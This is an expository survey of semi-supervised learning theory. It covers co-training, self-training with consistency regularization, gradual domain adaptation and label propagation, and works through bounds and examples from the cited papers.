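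Balcan and colleagues give an example in which page texts and link texts each fall into clusters, and all members of a cluster share a class. Under independence, pages in one course cluster would have links from every course link cluster, so a single round of labelling could reach nearly everything. Suppose instead that each page cluster is connected to only three link clusters. A label on one page then spreads through its cluster to those three link clusters, then to the other page clusters connected to them, and onward. Independence no longer holds, but the data still expands if the network of clusters is well connected.

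In an idealized run with ε = 0.5, both classifiers begin by being confident about the same 1% of course pages and learn each other's labels perfectly in every round. There must then be at least another 0.5% of pages on which exactly one is confident, so after a round of teaching both are confident about at least 1.5%. Coverage grows by at least half each round, to at least 7.6% after five rounds, 38.4% after nine and 57.7% after ten. After that, the pages on which neither is confident are the smaller group, and the minimum growth depends on their share instead. The uncovered share shrinks by at least a third each round and falls below 1% by round 20.

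Real classifiers miss some of the pages in their training region. Balcan and colleagues guarantee that, while coverage is low, it grows by at least a fraction ε/2 per round if each classifier misses at most a fraction ε/8 of those pages. With ε = 0.5, coverage grows by at least 25% per round, and at 25% it would take 18 rounds to rise from 1% to more than 50%.

### How a confident mistake spreads

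The proof requires classifiers that are never confidently wrong. Some simple classes of concept allow this. For example, if course pages filled a rectangle on a plot of two measurements, a classifier could draw the smallest rectangle around the known course pages. That rectangle lies inside the true one, so the classifier can miss course pages but cannot include other pages. The classifiers in the 1998 experiment used naive Bayes, a method that multiplies word probabilities and offers no such guarantee.

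Suppose the page classifier confidently labels a seminar page as a course page because it offers handouts. A link to the page reads "colloquium", so the link classifier learns to treat "colloquium" as a sign of a course page and labels other colloquium pages as course pages. From those pages, the page classifier learns to treat "speaker" and "abstract" as signs of a course page too. The mistake spreads just as a correct label would, because each classifier treats the other's labels as correct.

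Balcan and colleagues analyse this with an approximate growth rule. If the classifiers have confidently labelled a share x of a class, the next round adds εx(1 − x) to that share, and mistakes among the other pages grow by the same rule. The table uses this rule with ε = 0.5 and two equally common classes. At the start, the classifiers confidently label 1% of course pages and, by mistake, 0.1% of other pages. In the accuracy figures, every page without a confident label counts as "not a course page".

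| Round | Course pages labelled | Other pages wrongly labelled | Confident labels that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.8% | 91% | 53% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 5.6% | 88% | 68% |
| 14 | 85.8% | 24.3% | 78% | 81% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 87.9% | 53% | 56% |

For ten rounds the labels stay almost as accurate as at the start, because correct and mistaken labels multiply at similar rates. Then the classifiers run out of new course pages, while the number of mistakes keeps growing. Accuracy peaks in round 14 and falls close to that of guessing by round 20.

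Mistakes can also enter later, through pages whose text suggests one class and whose links suggest the other. Balcan and colleagues simulated this on random networks in which 10%, 1% or 0.1% of connections led to the wrong class. Coverage of the correct class grew exponentially, and the mistakes followed somewhat later. Accuracy began to fall roughly where their analysis predicts for equally common classes, when the shares of the two classes covered add up to 100%. Half of all pages then have a confident label, which a developer can observe without true labels. But this works as a stopping rule only if the classes are equally common and mistakes spread at the same rate as correct labels.

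Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, warn that confidently labeled examples may be no better than random ones when the confidence is unreliable. They also prove that the classifiers' error rates stop improving after a number of rounds. In their analysis, co-training improves on the initial classifiers if they disagree enough on unlabeled data, but it cannot help classifiers that always agree.

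### When both descriptions share a misleading cue

The independence formula can fail when the same cue misleads both classifiers. Suppose some courses are called "reading groups", both on their pages and in links to them. The supervisor wrongly labels these pages as something other than courses, and its error rate on covered course pages is again 20%. A student that reads the links repeats the supervisor's mistakes on 15% of the covered course pages and corrects them on 5%. It also mislabels 21% that the supervisor labeled correctly. The two disagree on 26% of the pages, as before, so the formula still gives the student an error rate of 10%. The student's actual error rate is 36%, because the formula treats shared errors as correct agreement.

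A shared cue can also determine which pages the supervisor covers. Suppose the supervisor labels a course page only if it contains a course number. Suppose also that links to those pages contain the number, while links to the remaining course pages give only a title, such as "Introduction to Compilers". A student can fit the supervisor's labels by recognising course numbers, without learning anything about the titles. The uncovered pages then have almost no covered neighbours with the same link text, so c is close to zero.

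*When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?* (Du, Ling and Zhou, 2010) measures how far datasets depart from the two assumptions. The sufficiency score is the highest error rate among classifiers that use one description, the other, or both. The dependence score is based on how much better one description predicts the other's features, within a class, than guessing each feature's most common value would. Lower scores mean a dataset is closer to meeting the assumptions. The course pages scored 0.12 for sufficiency and 0.15 for dependence, which fits the success of co-training on that data.

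They then took 30 other datasets, each with a single set of features, and split the features at random into two descriptions, 20 times per dataset. Co-training did significantly better than training on the labelled examples alone in 137 of the 600 cases and significantly worse in 132.

| Result of co-training | Cases | Mean sufficiency score | Mean dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 137 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
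| No significant difference | 331 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Worse | 132 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

When co-training did harm, the sufficiency score was about the same as when it made no difference, but the two descriptions were more dependent on each other. Splitting a feature set into two arbitrary halves is therefore not an adequate substitute for using descriptions with separate origins.

Choosing the halves carefully helped, but only with many labels. When Du and colleagues used each full labelled dataset to search for the split with the lowest combined score, co-training helped on 13 of the 30 datasets and hurt on one. When they searched using only the small labelled training set, it helped on eight and hurt on five. With so few examples, the dependence score was zero on 28 of the 30 datasets, even where larger samples would have revealed a connection. Developers with few labels have the most use for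 co-training, but they cannot reliably check whether the two descriptions are independent enough for it to work.

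## Image classifiers trained on their own labels

Co-training needs two descriptions of each input, but a photograph usually comes with only one, which is enough for self-training. In self-training, a supervisor classifier trained on some labelled images predicts labels for a larger unlabelled set, and a student trains on these predictions. The supervisor is often the same kind of network as the student, so the student's advantage has to come from how it trains.

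That advantage is usually consistency regularization, which penalises a student for giving an image and its altered copies different labels. In FixMatch, a widely used method, the network first labels a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a slightly shifted one. If the network is confident, it then trains to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) applies the same ideas to models that match images with text. The first pseudolabels come from a model with no training on the new images. The student trains first on the pseudolabels with the largest margin over the next-best class, then adds more in stages.

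### Neighbours made by altering an image

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain how consistency can correct a supervisor's mistakes. For each image x, they define a set B(x) that contains every image within a small distance r of some permitted alteration of x. Two images are neighbours if these sets overlap:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have an image in common}.

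Two photographs of dogs are neighbours if small changes to each can produce the same picture. An image and its neighbour are like the two descriptions of an example in co-training, except that they are strongly correlated rather than independent.

Expansion here applies within one class at a time. Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that belongs to a set V. The class has (a, c)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a satisfies

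Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c · Pᵢ(V), 1).

If c is 5, any 4% of the dog images must have a neighbourhood containing at least 20% of the dog images. The constants for the film reviews compared shares of two separate regions, so values below 1 were still useful. Here c compares a set with its own neighbourhood, which includes the set, so only values above 1 are useful.

A second condition keeps the classes apart by requiring that at most a share μ of images x have an image of another class in B(x). If heavy blurring can turn a picture of a wolf into a picture of a dog, the wolf picture counts towards μ. Stronger alterations enlarge the neighbourhoods and so raise c, but they may also raise μ.

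### How the training loss corrects mistakes

Let e be the supervisor's error rate, D the share of images on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and R the share on which the student gives some image in B(x) a different label from x. The student minimises

L = (c + 1)/(c − 1) · D + 2c/(c − 1) · R − e.

Wei and colleagues prove that a student's true error rate is never higher than L. A perfect classifier disagrees with the supervisor only on the supervisor's mistakes, so its D is e and its R is at most μ. Its loss is then at most 2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1). The trained student has the lowest loss available, which gives the theorem:

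student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · e + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of images, c is 5, and 1% of images have an altered copy that belongs to another class. The bound is 0.10 + 0.025, or 0.125. A student that copied every pseudolabel would have the supervisor's error rate of 0.20. Its D would be zero, so its loss would be 2.5R − 0.20. The loss cannot be lower than the error rate, so R would have to be at least 0.16, meaning the student would be inconsistent on at least 16% of images.

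The 0.10 comes from counting the images on which the student and supervisor disagree. Suppose the student is consistent everywhere and disagrees with the supervisor on 20% of images, as a perfect classifier would. If it repeated the supervisor's mistakes on 6% of images, then by expansion the neighbours of those images would make up at least 30% of all images. The supervisor mislabels only 20%, so at least 10% would be neighbours it labels correctly. The student would get these wrong, because it labels neighbours alike. It would also disagree with the supervisor on the 14% of images where it corrects a mistake, bringing the total disagreement to at least 24%, which contradicts the assumed 20%. The same reasoning limits repeated mistakes to 5% of images and new mistakes to another 5%.

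The theorem requires a factor c above 3 and a supervisor that mislabels less than a third of every class. The term 2/(c − 1) is below 1 only when c is above 3, so with a smaller factor the bound would not guarantee any improvement. If the supervisor mislabels a share ā of a class, the neighbours of those images cannot make up more than the whole class, so c cannot exceed 1/ā. It can therefore be above 3 only if ā is below a third. At an error rate of 20%, c can be at most 5.

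| Supervisor's error rate in every class | Largest possible c | Bound if μ = 0 | Bound if μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 5 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% | 2.6% |

With stronger expansion, the theory doesn't need pseudolabels. Suppose every set of up to half a class expands by a factor c > 1. A classifier that is as consistent as possible, while still predicting each class often enough, then recovers the true classes from the similarity between images, and labels are needed only to name them. Once the classes are correctly named, its error is at most max(c/(c − 1), 2) · μ, which is 3% when c is 1.5 and μ is 0.01.

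*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extended the pseudolabel theorem from accuracy to goals that weight some errors more heavily than others, and to measures that cannot be computed by averaging scores for individual images.

### Evidence that image data expand

A collection of images cannot show expansion directly, because any two photographs are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched the images that BigGAN, an image-generating network, could produce. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images from each of ten broad categories, such as dog, boat and fungus, and it had an error rate of 6.26%.

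They then took 200 new images from each category and adjusted the generator's input to search for a similar image that the classifier mislabelled. For 20% of the images, they found one within a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by 2.4% of its range. Mislabelled images made up 6.26% of the total, and their neighbours made up about 20%, or 3.2 times as many.

This factor is only just above the required 3, and it describes the mislabelled set as a whole, while the theorem applies only if every subset of that size or smaller expands. If the factor held for all of them and μ were zero, the bound would be 5.7%, hardly better than the supervisor's error rate. The student's error rate was lower, at 4.31%, after training on 10,000 further unlabelled images per category with a penalty for inconsistency under small changes to an image. The student also correctly labelled 67% of the mislabelled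 neighbours left from the search after Wei and colleagues removed those almost identical to the starting image. It corrected the closest ones most often, as expected from the theory.

In a second set of experiments, the supervisor learned from one dataset and labelled all the training images of another. The full method in the table adds a stronger form of consistency training and lets the student ignore some pseudolabels that are hard to fit.

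| Labelled images → new images | Supervisor | Pseudolabels only | With consistency | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 46.8% |
| Handwritten digits → altered digits (MNIST-M) | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 93.8% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 86.3% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
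| Synthetic road signs → real road signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Objects (STL-10) → objects (CIFAR-10) | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.0% |

In three of the six cases, the supervisor was wrong on more than a third of the new images, so the theorem did not apply, but the student still improved. Self-training can therefore work above the one-third limit, which is a condition of the proof. The scores somewhat overstate performance because each is the student's best during training, measured with true labels for the new dataset.

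Wei and colleagues also removed the pseudolabels but kept the consistency training and the labels for the original dataset. Accuracy fell below the supervisor's in five of the six cases. In practice, the pseudolabels did more than attach names to classes that consistency training had already separated.

### Why the supervisor must label two thirds of the inputs

In these experiments every new image had a pseudolabel, so T, the uncovered set, was empty. Lang and colleagues adapt the theorem to a supervisor that abstains by counting each abstention as a mistake. Abstentions and wrong labels together must then make up less than a third of every class, so coverage must be above two thirds even if all the labels are correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong, coverage must be above 74%. The film rule covers 6% of reviews, far too few for the adapted theorem to apply.

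Even with enough coverage, the bound guarantees little about the student's accuracy on T. Suppose a supervisor labels 900 of 1,000 inputs, 90 of them wrongly, and abstains on the other 100. Counting abstentions as errors, its error rate is 19%. If c is 5 and μ is 0.01, the student's error is at most 12%, or 120 inputs, so the student could be wrong on all 100 uncovered inputs and still be within the bound. Lang and colleagues' bound for the film reviews treats T separately and has no coverage requirement.

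### Labels that pass from one subgroup to another

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, also treat the two sets separately. They divide S and T into subgroups and pair each covered subgroup Sᵢ with an uncovered subgroup Tᵢ of the same true class. For example, the labelled dogs might be poodles eating dog food, and the unlabelled dogs might be Labradors eating meat.

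The supervisor may be wrong about every image in T. On each Sᵢ, it only has to give the true label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. Tᵢ's share of T can be at most r times Sᵢ's share of S, so every uncovered subgroup Tᵢ has a labelled counterpart Sᵢ.

The student must be consistent on all but a share μ of images, with S and T counted equally. Of the students that meet this condition, training picks the one that agrees most with the supervisor on S. Training therefore uses the uncovered images, but without labels. In the film experiment, by contrast, the student trained only on covered reviews.

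Expansion now applies to each pair of subgroups. Any set that makes up at most half of a pair must have neighbours in that pair amounting to at least c times its size, or to the whole pair, with c above 1. Then

error on T ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ.

The proof first shows that a consistent student gives nearly all of a typical pair the same label. A student that split the pair between two labels would be inconsistent on the many images that expansion puts near the dividing line. If the shared label were wrong, the student would contradict the supervisor on Sᵢ more often than a perfect classifier would. Training selects for agreement on S, so this can happen only in pairs that make up a small part of S. The ratio r then limits how much of T belongs to those pairs.

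Suppose there are two classes, the supervisor is right on 80% of each covered subgroup, c is 2 and r is 1. The margin γ is then 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If μ is 0.001, the error on T is at most 4%. If μ is 0.01, the bound rises to 40%, so it is useful only when altered images almost never cross into another class. As μ approaches zero, the bound also approaches zero, no matter how inaccurate the supervisor is on T, whereas the earlier bound keeps a term proportional to the supervisor's error.

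Cai and colleagues tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a task in which the labelled and unlabelled images of each broad category come from different subcategories. They compared FixMatch with DANN and MDD, two methods designed to make the features of labelled and unlabelled images similar overall.

| Method | Accuracy on labelled subcategories | Accuracy on unlabelled subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled images only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
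| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch gained almost 16 points on the unlabelled subcategories and lost one point on the labelled ones. All four students started from SwAV, a network already trained without labels to cluster similar images and keep altered copies of an image together. Cai and colleagues chose it because they expected it to place subcategories of the same category close to each other. The comparison therefore shows what consistency training adds to suitable features, but not how well it would work with poor ones. It also doesn't test the size of the bound, because that would require values for c, μ and γ.

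Gains were much smaller on two older benchmarks, where the two sets of images differ mainly in style, as drawings and photographs do. Adding FixMatch after MDD raised average accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8% on one and from 68.0% to 69.6% on the other.

Cai and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for partners too far apart to expand into each other directly. This version requires a larger unlabelled set that fills the gap between them.

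### Crossing a large gap in small steps

Data that change over time often contain such a bridge. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to sort American high-school portraits by gender. They had labels for 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 and wanted to classify 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. A network trained on the older photographs correctly classified 98% of other photographs from the same years but only about 75% of the later ones.

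In gradual self-training, a classifier labels the photographs taken just after those it was trained on, and a new classifier is trained on those labels. Each new classifier then supervises the next one by labelling the next batch. Kumar and colleagues also tried this with handwritten digits, where the labelled images were rotated by up to 5 degrees, the target images by 55 to 60 degrees, and the intermediate ones by angles in between. No digit appeared at more than one angle, so the classifier could not follow a single image as it turned.

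| Accuracy on the target images | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on target images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third method used the same intermediate images as the fourth but ignored their order, and gained far less. Most of its early pseudolabels for strongly rotated digits were presumably wrong. With small steps, the supervisor at each stage labels only images similar to those it has just learned from, so most of its labels are right.

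The steps must be small for each image; a gradual change in the overall mixture is not enough. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 20 stages in which the share of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees rose steadily from 5% to 100%, with no digits at intermediate angles. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with no intermediate stages. They therefore measure a shift in their theory by the greatest distance any input must move to turn one stage into the next.

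Training must also push the student to differ from its supervisor. A student that can reproduce the supervisor exactly already fits every pseudolabel, so training puts no pressure on it to adapt. Regularization, which limits how freely the student can fit, favors a boundary well away from the new images. On the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with regularization and 45.8% without it, and more data did not close the gap. Replacing definite labels with the supervisor's probabilities lowered accuracy to 44.1%.

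### When errors accumulate

Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much one step can cost. They use a loss between 0 and 1 that counts wrong answers in full and also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary. Let ρ be the size of the shift and 1/R the margin that the classifier tries to keep between the boundary and the data. If ρ is smaller than 1/R, then

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + sampling error,

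where α* is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier could have on the new data. The multiplier is never below 2, and it is 4 when the shift is half the margin. Over T steps, the limit grows as the multiplier to the power T + 1. With unlimited data, a shift of half the margin and an initial loss of 0.001, the limit is 0.256 after three steps and exceeds 1, its maximum, after four.

Kumar and colleagues show that this growth can actually occur. They construct data on which the loss has a lower bound that starts at half the initial loss and doubles every two steps until it reaches 0.5. An initial loss of 0.01 therefore becomes at least 0.16 after ten steps. But if the first classifier has zero loss, a zero-loss classifier exists at every stage, and data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero for any number of steps. Without self-training on the intermediate images, a classifier that is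 right on every original image can be wrong on every image two shifts later, and self-training directly on those later images then only teaches the student the wrong labels.

Errors can even shrink if the two classes form round, equally wide clouds of points that move slowly enough compared with the distance between them. Given unlimited unlabelled data, a classifier that starts close to the best one then matches the best one at every later stage.

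*ADAPT* (2025) uses the one-step theorem to support self-training for malware detectors as malicious programs change over time. The theorem assumes that the share of each class stays constant, which a sudden wave of malware would violate. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) assumes that the inputs shift while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues need only a good classifier at each stage, which can differ from stage to stage.

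Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the multiplication with addition. If each stage has n unlabelled inputs and the average distance between stages is Δ, then, leaving out constants and smaller terms,

final error ≤ initial error + TΔ + T/√n.

The argument assumes that a classifier's output and loss change smoothly with the input. Between two stages, its error can then rise at most in proportion to the distance between them, and each step of training on its pseudolabels adds a sampling error. TΔ is the length of the whole path from the first stage to the last.

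Neither bound is better in every case. With zero initial error and unlimited data, the bound of Kumar and colleagues can stay at zero, while the new one still grows with the length of the path. The smoothness argument also applies to the original classifier without any adaptation. Its error on the target is at most its initial error plus a multiple of the direct distance, which is no more than TΔ. The additive bound therefore explains why errors need not multiply, but not why small steps raised accuracy on rotated digits from 32% to 88%. The margin argument comes closer, because it shows how each new classifier can restore the margin lost in the last shift.

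The additive bound suggests using an intermediate number of steps, since each shift is large with too few steps and sampling errors add up with too many. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps on four datasets, including rotated digits and the portraits, and found that the error on the target first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

The bound is also lower when the path is shorter. A follow-up, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), recommends that developers who can create intermediate data place them close to the shortest route between the first and last stages. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025) applies this approach to graph data, such as networks of linked documents. Its error bound has an extra term for generated stages that miss the ideal route, and this term grows with the number of steps.

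Repeated self-training can also do harm when the data do not shift. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a linear model that predicts a number from more features than it has training examples. The first model learns from real but noisy values, and each later model learns only from the previous model's predictions on new inputs. Each round removes some of the noise left over from the first fit, but also some of the signal.

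Their formulas show the trade-off for a case with twice as many features as examples, noise with a variance of 1, and a signal of unit strength along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others. The expected squared error is 1.07 for the first model and 0.69, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.91 after one to four rounds of self-training, so two rounds are best. After many more, the model loses the signal entirely. A stronger signal lasts longer, which leaves more rounds to remove noise. Wu and colleagues also give a method for estimating the best stopping point from the training data.

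## Two crescents of points with one label each

Gradual self-training carried labels to distant photographs through the ones in between. A standard example from semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones, shows the same idea. Points on a plane form two interlocking crescents. Each crescent is a separate class and has only one labelled point. Those two points are the covered set S, and all the others are T.

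Suppose one crescent is the upper half of a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the other is the lower half of an equal circle around (1, 0.5). A classifier that gives every point the label of the nearer labelled point mislabels about 17% of the points if the labelled points are the midpoints of the crescents, and about 76% if they are the two inner tips. A method that passes labels only between close neighbours labels every point correctly in both cases, because the points along each crescent are close together and the crescents are never less than half a radius apart.

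### Three assumptions about where labels change

Under the cluster assumption, two inputs share a label if a path through densely populated regions connects them. Rigollet (2007) makes this precise in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. For a chosen density λ, the clusters are the connected pieces of the region where the inputs are at least that dense, and the best label must be the same throughout each cluster. Lowering λ brings more inputs into clusters, but it also makes the assumption stricter, because clusters grow and may merge.

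The low-density assumption is that class boundaries run through sparse regions. Rigollet treats it as another version of the cluster assumption, and for a given λ the two are nearly equivalent. If every cluster has a single label, no boundary can cross a region denser than λ. The assumptions differ when "sparse" means sparser than the surroundings. A thin trail of points between the crescents could be denser than λ, which would merge them into one cluster with two labels. The boundary could still cross the trail at a point sparser than either crescent.

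The manifold assumption is that inputs lie near a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that labels vary smoothly along it. Photographs of a turning cup, for example, have thousands of pixels but differ only in the cup's angle of rotation.

| Data | Cluster | Low-density | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate crescents, one class each | holds | holds | holds |
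| The same crescents joined by a thin trail denser than λ | fails | holds | holds |
| Two separate round clumps that fill a 20-dimensional space, one class each | holds | holds | fails |
| Points spread evenly around a ring, one class in each half | fails | fails | holds |
| Points spread evenly along a spiral, classed by whether they lie left or right of its centre | fails | fails | fails |

On the spiral, the label changes every half turn, so passing labels along the curve spreads mistakes. A vertical line through the centre separates the classes perfectly, and a learner that ignored the unlabelled points could find that line.

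The low-density assumption can mislead even when each class forms a single hump, as Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) show in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions on a line, centred at 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, where the combined data are densest. If the second class has its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the combined data do have a dip, but it is at about 2.4 and the best boundary is at about 1.7. Cutting at the dip raises the error rate from about 8.5% to 10.7%. (Ben-David and colleagues give 0.17 and 0.21, which are the error rates of the two classes added together.)

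### Label propagation and a chain of six points

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, turn such assumptions into an algorithm. They treat every input as a node in a graph and link inputs i and j with a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger the closer the inputs are. Labelled nodes keep their values, 0 or 1. The other nodes take the values f that minimise

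E(f) = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)².

A difference in value across a strong link is expensive, so values change mainly across weak links. At the minimum, every unlabelled node has the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

fⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼfᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ.

A function with this property is called harmonic. Repeatedly setting each unlabelled node to the weighted average of its neighbours' values produces it, which is why the method is also known as label propagation. The value of f at a node is also the probability that a random walk starting there, following links in proportion to their weights, reaches a node labelled 1 before one labelled 0. Nodes with values above ½ get the label 1.

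In a row of six points, the first is labelled 0, the last is labelled 1, and each point is linked only to the ones beside it. Zhu and colleagues compare the graph to an electric circuit, which makes the values easy to calculate. Each link is a resistor whose resistance is one divided by the link's weight, and the two ends are held at 0 and 1 volt. A point's value is the resistance between it and the 0 end, divided by the resistance of the whole chain.

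| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All links equal | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Link between points 2 and 3 ten times weaker | 0 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |

With equal links, 2 of the chain's 5 units of resistance lie between the third point and the end labeled 0, so the third point's value is 0.40 and its label is 0. Weakening the link between the second and third points raises that link's resistance from 1 to 10. Now 11 of 14 units lie between the third point and the end labeled 0, so the third point's value rises to about 0.79 and its label becomes 1, although neither of the given labels changed. The class boundary moves from the middle of the chain to the weakest link, as the low-density assumption requires.

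The result depends on how the method converts distances into link weights. Zhu and colleagues use weights that fall as exp(−distance²/σ²), where the developer chooses the length σ. If σ equals the usual spacing between points, a link across a gap 1.8 times as wide is a tenth as strong. If σ is three times the spacing, the same gap weakens the link by less than a quarter. With this larger σ, if we count only links between adjacent points, the third point gets 0.43 and keeps the label 0.

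The choice of features matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate handwritten 1s from 2s, with 1,100 images of each, using pixel-by-pixel distances. Most values were close to 1, so the threshold of ½ classified most images as 1s. The order of the values was still informative, and accuracy rose significantly when they rescaled the totals for the two classes to match each class's expected share.

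They estimated those shares from randomly chosen labelled images. A weak supervisor's covered set may not give accurate shares. The two-word film rule, for instance, covers about twice as many negative reviews as positive ones, although the two classes are equally common overall.

### Whether unlabelled points help

If the clusters are known, Rigollet's classifier takes a majority vote among the labelled points in each one. Let δⱼ be cluster j's share of all inputs, multiplied by the average certainty of its labels, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a label that never varies. With n randomly chosen labelled points, the expected error inside the clusters exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

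2 Σ δⱼ exp(−nδⱼ²/2).

For two equal crescents whose labels are certain, both values of δ are 0.5 and the bound is 2exp(−n/8), which is 16% with 20 labels and 1.3% with 40. In ordinary supervised learning, doubling the number of labels typically at best halves the excess error. If the clusters have to be estimated from m unlabelled points, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as a power of m.

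Unlabelled points don't speed up learning outside the clusters, and Rigollet suggests that a classifier with few labels might abstain there. The bound also assumes that labels fall at random, so every large cluster soon gets some. If a weak supervisor abstains on a whole cluster, unlabelled points can reveal the cluster's shape but not its label.

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, ask when the clusters can be found at all. Their answer compares the gap between clusters with the typical distance between neighbouring points, which is roughly n^(−1/d) for n points in a d-dimensional unit cube. On a unit square, 100 labelled points are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabelled ones about 0.01 apart. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the possibilities are:

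| Gap between clusters | Labelled points reveal it | Unlabelled points reveal it | Unlabelled points help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.03 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.003 | no | no | no |

If the clusters overlap, the density of points jumps at the edges of the overlap, so unlabelled points help whenever the overlap is wide enough to detect from them. Singh and colleagues calculate the gain for predicting a number that varies smoothly within each cluster. For points on a plane and a function with two derivatives, the squared error with n labelled points can fall as n^(−2/3) when unlabelled points help, while no supervised learner can guarantee better than n^(−1/2). But this requires far more than n⁴ unlabelled points, so 100 labelled points would need far more than 100 million unlabelled ones.

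Ben-David and colleagues drop any assumption that connects labels to the shape of the data, and they reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They give the learner perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed and ask how many labels this saves. In their simplest case, inputs lie on a line and every input below some threshold has the label 1. Stretching the line turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one and still leaves a single threshold, so the density of the inputs gives no clue to where the threshold is.

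Knowing the distribution helps only by letting the learner place its threshold where it splits the probability between the last known 1 and the first known 0 in half. This roughly halves the number of labels needed. For an error below 5% with 95% confidence, 60 labels are enough without unlabelled data and 37 with it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the saving is at most a constant factor for thresholds and unions of intervals on a line, and conjecture that the same holds generally.

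Ben-David and colleagues also find that Rigollet's assumption reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d, the number of dimensions. This is consistent with Rigollet's fast rate because the two results cover different sets of problems. Rigollet's rate requires δ to stay above a fixed minimum, while Ben-David and colleagues allow clusters whose labels are close to coin tosses. Finding the majority label in such a cluster takes many labels even if its outline is known. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of this theory, also notes that Rigollet's analysis does not hold uniformly over all distributions.

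*When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) traces several of these conflicts to the way papers compare learners. Some papers give the semi-supervised learner the exact distribution of inputs. Others, including Singh and colleagues in some of their cases, let the problem change with the amount of data, so that the gap is always too narrow to find with the labelled points but wide enough to find with the unlabelled ones.

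Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of problems, unlabelled points cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable if their number, u, depends only on the number of labelled points, ℓ. Any method that succeeds with ℓ labelled and u unlabelled points also succeeds with ℓ + u labelled points if u of the labels are discarded, so the problem was already learnable from labelled points alone.

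Unlabelled points can still make learning faster. In one of their examples there are two possible inputs, and each has the label 1 with probability equal to its frequency. If one input makes up 60% of the data, it has the label 1 60% of the time, and the other has it 40% of the time, so counting the inputs is enough to find the best label for each. With ℓ labelled points alone, the excess error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Adding u unlabelled points makes it shrink at least as fast as 1/√(ℓ + u), so adding 10,000 unlabelled points to 100 labelled ones can reduce the excess error from the order of 0.1 to 0.01.

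Göpfert and colleagues call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally. The gain comes from an assumed link between how common an input is and its label. Unlabelled points cannot confirm that link because they have no labels.

### How unlimited unlabelled data can spoil label propagation

Label propagation can get worse as the number of unlabelled points grows, even though more points should reveal the shape of the data more clearly. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) keep the number of labels fixed and let the number of unlabelled points go to infinity. On a line, the result is sensible if links shorten at a suitable rate as points are added. Values then change at a rate proportional to 1/p², where p is the density, so they change nine times as fast where points are a third as dense. The weak link in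 the six-point chain has the same effect.

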